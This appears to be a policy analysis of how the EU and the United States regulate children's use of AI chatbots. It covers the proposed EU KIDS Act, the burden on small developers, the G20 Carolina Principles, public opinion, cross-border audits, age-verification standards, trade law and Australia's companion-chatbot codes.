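If companies apply EU standards everywhere, people outside Europe help pay for them, as the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* points out. The paper also warns that European law-makers have become overconfident in their influence. If companies build a separate product for Europe, more of the burden falls on users there, who get features late or not at all.

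Smaller developers may suffer most. Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) reports an industry insider's warning that more digital rules could make it harder for small European developers to compete. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an age check, a risk assessment and legal advice cost $500,000 a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 10% for one that earns $5 million. In Euronews' *The EU Kids Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock argues that the rules could also affect developers who never thought of children as customers.

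American companies would have to meet the same rules in Europe, but they have an advantage because they can start at home. A new company in Austin can test a companion app on Americans and find out whether anyone wants it before dealing with Article 14, while a company in Lisbon would have to comply before serving its first teenage customer in Portugal.

The EU KIDS Act's exemptions for small firms are narrow. Roeingh points out that micro and small enterprises would be exempt only from the duty to keep monitoring risks after release. The DSA has a broader exemption, but it makes no difference to standalone companion apps because Article 28 does not cover them.

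A wider exemption for small companies could cover apps that many teenagers use. The EU generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover. A company with ten employees can build a companion app on someone else's model and reach a million teenagers. A child is no safer because the company is small, and a small company is less likely to employ anyone who knows about child psychology. Legislators should therefore reduce the paperwork for small firms but hold them to the same design limits.

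Duties should also not jump suddenly when a company grows. KIBV (2026), a German AI association, complained that the AI Act's innovation support originally covered only small and medium-sized firms and left out those just above the size limit. The Digital Omnibus on AI was meant to extend some of this support to somewhat larger companies. A similar transition would suit the EU KIDS Act, since a popular app can pass a size limit within months.

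Penalties could also pose a greater risk to a very small developer in California than in Europe. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized firm is the lower of a percentage of revenue and a fixed amount. A company with $5 million in revenue would therefore risk at most $150,000 for breaking a duty whose fine is capped at 3% of revenue. Under SB 243, 5,000 proven violations would cost it a whole year's revenue. The GDPR and the Online Safety Act allow fines far above that revenue, but regulators must keep them proportionate.

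Large companies could reduce the burden by selling a ready-made teenage mode along with their models. A developer in Lisbon could then buy tested settings for memory, crisis response and emotional language instead of designing its own. The developer would still be responsible for its app and would depend even more on its suppliers, most of which are American.

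## Do the two sides disagree about protecting children, or about who decides?

A company could satisfy both European and American rules for teenagers with a single chatbot, because so far none of the rules contradict each other. Yet the governments often talk as if they wanted opposite things. In early September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes the EU, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. There the US government launched the Carolina Principles, a set of guidelines for regulating new technologies, and urged other governments not to create new rules or regulators for AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, who also attended, argued that the United States was ending up with much the same protections as Europe.

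### The case that both sides want the same thing

Virkkunen says, "The differences are not so big when we look at it in practice" (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She says Europe regulates in advance, while American protections come through court cases and state laws. In the Axios interview where she made this argument (*EU tech chief*, 2026), she also said the two sides have "very similar concerns".

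The rules for children's chatbots are some good evidence for her view. California acted before the Commission did, and Washington State's coming limits on emotional manipulation resemble Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act. The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee apparently approved 22–0, goes further on companion chatbots than the Commission's proposal. Some details also look similar. According to Stan, Meta's August settlement with state attorneys general would limit teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, and the EU KIDS Act would limit 13- and 14-year-olds to one hour.

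Although the two sides have similar concerns, they may not protect children equally well. A lawsuit usually starts after a child has been hurt, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it, so Meta's promises do not protect a teenager who uses Character.AI.

Opinion polls support Virkkunen more clearly, because most American voters don't share their government's dislike of regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a Democratic-leaning polling project, but 61% of the Republicans it surveyed also wanted more. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard and Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, the kind of body Washington was advising other countries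 not to create.

Support is even higher when pollsters ask about children. National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) found that, among 1,511 parents of American public-school pupils, 79% would require minors to get a parent's permission before using a chatbot, and 85% would require chatbots to alert parents when a child asks about harmful or illegal behaviour. Republican and Democratic parents gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also found overwhelming support for rules on chatbots that harm children.

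Both organisations campaign for such rules, and people readily agree to protections when nobody mentions a drawback. Age checks have an obvious drawback, and support for them is weaker. Vilcarino (2026), in *'Not Meant for Children'*, reports a Common Sense Media survey in which just over half of American adults wanted age verification for AI services and chatbots. More than a third named privacy and data security as their biggest worry about it.

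The best comparison of American and European opinion is about social media rather than chatbots. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports that 56% of 9,750 American adults surveyed favoured a ban and 21% opposed it. Support was slightly higher among Republicans than Democrats. In a European survey published the same month by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, 63% wanted EU rules restricting children's access by age, through a ban (36%) or a delay (27%). Only 13% would leave the matter to parents and schools. The questions differ too much for a precise ranking, but Americans don't seem to want noticeably less protection for children than Europeans do.

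Europeans also seem willing to accept some conflict. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group People vs Big Tech, between 60% and 73% supported the EU defending online safety and privacy even if this damaged relations with the United States. Support might have been lower if the question had mentioned tariffs on the respondent's own employer. A poll asking Americans whether they mind the EU deciding how ChatGPT treats children in Europe would also be useful.

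### What the Carolina Principles ask governments to do

The strongest evidence against convergence is what American officials said at Chapel Hill. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Countries that signed would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to a Reuters report, carried by GDN Online, on the prepared remarks of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

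The text that ministers adopted is milder. G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) recommends that governments apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and focus new regulation on matters that existing law "cannot adequately address". It also recommends that they consider what people lose if a useful technology arrives late. The Principles never mention children. They do not advise governments to avoid new regulators, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) says they do.

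The document also calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Kratsios said that adopting the Principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators, according to *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026). An EU official could reasonably quote both statements to defend the EU KIDS Act.

Every G20 member, including the EU, endorsed the Principles on 2 September, and the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act fifteen days later. The proposal is probably consistent with that endorsement, because no existing European law clearly covers a chatbot that fosters dependency over months, and existing authorities would enforce the new rules. An American critic could reply that ChatGPT would then face two European laws for the same feature, which looks like the duplication the Principles warn against. The wording allows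 both readings because China, Russia, France and the United States all had to accept it. G20 leaders were due to consider the Principles at their December summit in Florida, but their approval would not make the Principles binding.

The US government's actions since 2025 are better evidence of its position than the Principles are. It has threatened tariffs over European fines and tried to block state AI laws, offering to support federal rules for children in exchange. The White House therefore seems to object less to protecting children than to letting the EU or California decide how American companies must do it.

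### What they still disagree about

| Question | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| When does the law step in? | Mostly before harm, through duties on companies | Mostly after harm, through lawsuits, though several bills would add earlier duties |
| Do the rules cover general conversational chatbots? | Yes, under the proposed EU KIDS Act | It depends on the state or bill |
| Who may inspect a model? | The Commission's AI Office, by law | Federal officials, by voluntary arrangement |
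| Who collects the money? | Public budgets | States, the federal government and injured families |

The technology executives at Chapel Hill mostly wanted lawmakers to wait for harm before regulating. SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk argued that new things should be "default legal", Axios reports. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, according to The Star.

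The economist Steven Shavell set out in 1984 when liability or regulation works better. Liability has an advantage when companies understand a risk better than regulators do, because they can find the cheapest way to prevent it. Regulation has an advantage when a company could not pay for the harm it caused or when victims would rarely sue. OpenAI knows far more about ChatGPT than any official does and could pay a large judgment, but a two-person company with a companion app could not pay one. A teenager who slowly loses touch with her friends is unlikely to sue, or to be able to prove that a chatbot was the cause. Regulation is therefore needed more for dependency than for suicide, because a bereaved family has a reason to sue and a record of the conversations.

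Europe and the United States are also borrowing from each other. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for medically recognised psychological harm from a defective product without proving that the company was careless. The SAFE KIDS Act would require American companies to assess risks before launch.

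Europe and the United States are each divided over how far the rules should cover general chatbots. The EU would give general chatbots the same duties as companion chatbots, but Britain's planned age gate might not cover ChatGPT. In the United States, the National Parents Union complained in March that the House's KIDS Act exempted chatbots that were "incidental" to a company's main service. Under that wording, a social network could have argued that its built-in chatbot was exempt. The House changed the bill before passing it.

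Governments on both sides want to examine models before the public can use them. Axios reports that the Trump administration has a voluntary framework that could give officials access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model. The EU is preparing its own plan for pre-release testing. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand information, and on 1 September the Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright, according to Stan.

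American officials may resist letting foreign governments inspect models that can break into computer networks. Child-safety inspectors need much less access. They could learn most of what they need by posing as teenagers on ordinary accounts, if the company let them run long simulated conversations. Negotiators should keep the two kinds of inspection separate, or a dispute about hacking could block a test of whether a chatbot discourages a child from going to bed.

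Money is the hardest of the four subjects. The Meta settlement is reportedly worth billions of dollars, far more than all the DSA fines so far, yet the US government is not known to have called it an attack on an American company. Two differences are that Meta agreed to the settlement and that American states receive the money.

Prosecutors in different countries have shared penalties in bribery cases. In January 2020, the aircraft maker Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion, of which France received about €2.1 billion, Britain almost €1 billion and the United States a little over €500 million. Regulators could try something similar if one chatbot harmed children in both Europe and the United States, but they would have to investigate at the same time and agree on what the company did wrong. The Commission also has little reason to share a fine for harm to European children.

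### Accepting each other's audits

The EU and the United States have accepted each other's product tests before. In 1998 they signed a mutual recognition agreement that covered telecoms equipment, medical devices and medicines, among other goods. For telecoms equipment, each side kept its own rules, but an approved American laboratory could test a product against European requirements and European authorities would accept the result.

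The telecoms part worked, but the part on medical devices never came into operation, and American drug regulators began relying on European factory inspections only in 2017, nineteen years after the signing. Regulators evidently need a long time to trust one another, even when they are inspecting something as tangible as a drug factory.

This is still a better model for chatbots than the Data Privacy Framework, which depended on a finding of equivalent protection. An auditor could report how often a chatbot acted hurt when simulated teenagers said goodbye, and each government could apply its own limit to that number, so they would not have to agree on how much emotional pressure is too much. The company would pay for one audit instead of several, and fewer outsiders would need access to its product.

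One obstacle is that the two sides have different rules on who may audit. The DSA bars an auditor that has sold the company other services in the previous 12 months. Under the SAFE KIDS Act's stricter three-year rule, a firm that OpenAI paid for its European audit could not carry out the American one. The bill would let the FTC avoid this problem by accepting the European report. The United States also has no federal audit of chatbots for Europe to recognise until Congress passes a law.

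The Chapel Hill meeting gave negotiators a possible opening. In their joint statement, the G20 (2026) ministers recognised that AI tools could "minimize duplicative testing and market-specific modifications" and help compare safety data between trading partners. The statement concerns products in general, but its wording does not exclude chatbots.

### Agreeing on how to check an age

Engineers have agreed on more than governments have. The IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, published a standard for online age verification, IEEE 2089.1, in 2024. The first part of an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566, followed in December 2025. It provides a framework for judging age-assurance systems on effectiveness, privacy and security, among other things.

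Common standards would make claims such as Yoti's 99.3% success rate easier to compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests software that estimates age from faces. In its first report, published in 2024, none of the six programs tested was clearly the best, and errors were almost always more common for women's faces. European regulators could use such results without accepting any American law.

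The standards are voluntary, and they do not specify which services must check ages or how old a user must be. An American court could strike down a requirement to use even an excellent age check if it burdened too much lawful speech.

A shared age signal would go further, because a company could use the same information in both places. The signal that California's AB 1043 introduces in January 2027 has four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. These ranges would be enough for chatbots, where the main dividing lines in the EU KIDS Act are at 13 and 18, but not for social media, where the EU proposal also has a limit at 15.

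The difficulty is that California's signal depends on an age that someone types in, whereas the EU's age-verification app can start from an identity document. *European Commission presented guidelines and age verification app prototype*, a notice from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, lists Denmark, Greece, Spain, France and Italy as the first countries to adopt the app. The app uses the same technical specifications as the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026. Its proof of age also follows the format that several American states use for driving licences on phones, so a company could read both with much the same software.

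Regulators on both sides could combine the two systems by accepting a device's signal that a user is a child and asking for stronger proof only when it indicates an adult. Teenagers often pretend to be adults, but adults have little reason to do the reverse. The combined system would protect most children whose parents set up their phones honestly. It would not remove the American objection to age checks for adults, and it would miss a child using a parent's old phone.

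### Cooperation among regulators

Australia, Britain, Ireland and Fiji founded the Global Online Safety Regulators Network in 2022, and regulators from countries including France, South Korea and South Africa joined later. The network has mostly produced joint statements and comparisons of its members' powers. It cannot order a company to do anything, and no American regulator is known to have joined.

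The FTC would be the obvious candidate, and it has helped foreign regulators before. A 2006 law, the US SAFE WEB Act, lets it share evidence with them and investigate on their behalf. In 2016 the FTC worked with the Canadian and Australian privacy regulators on a data breach at Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. But the law generally requires the foreign case to involve conduct similar to what American consumer law forbids. The FTC could probably help Ofcom with a company that lied about its age checks, but it would have more trouble helping the Commission with an overly affectionate chatbot, unless the chatbot also deceived or unfairly harmed its users.

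Politics is a larger obstacle than the law. The FTC's chairman warned companies about foreign online-safety rules in 2025, so he would find it awkward to join a network that enforces those rules. State attorneys general might be easier partners because they have their own cases against chatbot companies and are independent of the White House.

Cooperation would help most with gathering evidence. Even without agreeing on any rules, regulators in several countries could ask a company the same questions and compare the answers, or share a set of test conversations.

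### An exception for children in trade agreements

World Trade Organization rules on services allow countries to restrict trade to protect public morals, health or safety, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly. The United States has used this exception to defend its own restrictions on foreign websites. In 2003 Antigua complained about the American ban on online gambling, and Washington replied that the ban protected people from fraud and kept children from gambling, among other things. In 2005 the WTO's appeals body accepted that a country could ban online gambling for such reasons. But it ruled against the United States on one point, because an American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races.

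The EU KIDS Act could have a similar weakness, because it applies to European and American chatbots alike but exempts public services. If a French ministry offered pupils a chatbot with a long memory while OpenAI had to turn off ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI could make an argument similar to the one about horse racing. Legislators can avoid this by making the exemption depend on a chatbot's features instead of its owner.

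The United States has also written child protection into a trade agreement. The USMCA, its 2020 agreement with Canada and Mexico, limits the countries' power to hold internet services liable for what users post. In an annex, the three countries accept that measures against the sexual exploitation of children online are necessary to protect public morals. Negotiators could add a similar sentence to the EU–US trade deal, stating that rules protecting minors from harmful chatbot design are not "unjustified digital trade barriers".

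That sentence would settle the question of principle and make a tariff over Article 14 harder to justify. Washington would probably want a narrow definition, since the EU could otherwise describe much of the DSA as child protection. The Antigua case shows that an exception or a ruling can achieve little against a powerful country. In 2007, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not change its law. A promise in the trade deal would not legally prevent a Section 301 investigation either.

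### Did Australia get the same reaction?

Australia adopted rules for companion chatbots before the EU did. In September 2025 its online-safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that took effect in March 2026. They require companion chatbots that can produce sexual content or encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating to check users' ages and keep such material away from children. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she had heard reports of children as young as ten spending up to five hours a day with AI companions.

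On 20 October 2025, six weeks after eSafety registered the codes, President Trump and Australia's prime minister signed an agreement on critical minerals at the White House. Three days later, eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion services, including Character.AI, demanding that they explain how they protected children. The US government is not known to have threatened tariffs over the codes or the notices.

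American politicians did attack eSafety, but over a different issue. In April 2024 eSafety ordered X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked the posts in Australia but refused to remove them worldwide. A judge declined to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide them everywhere, and eSafety dropped the case. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Inman Grant to testify and called her a "zealot for global takedowns". American trade complaints about Australian technology policy have mostly been about money, such as making platforms pay news publishers.

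This fits the view that Washington reacts mainly to fines, payments and rules that reach Americans. But Australia is an imperfect substitute for the EU. It has only about 27 million people, it buys more goods from the United States than it sells there, and it has minerals that Washington wants. Its maximum penalty is also a fixed sum that a company like OpenAI could easily pay, while the EU's maximum rises with a company's worldwide revenue.

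The Australian codes also leave out the most contested parts of the European proposal. They focus on harmful content and age checks, so they offer little evidence of how Washington would react to limits on memory or emotional dependency. Its reaction to a large Australian penalty against an American chatbot company would be a more useful comparison.
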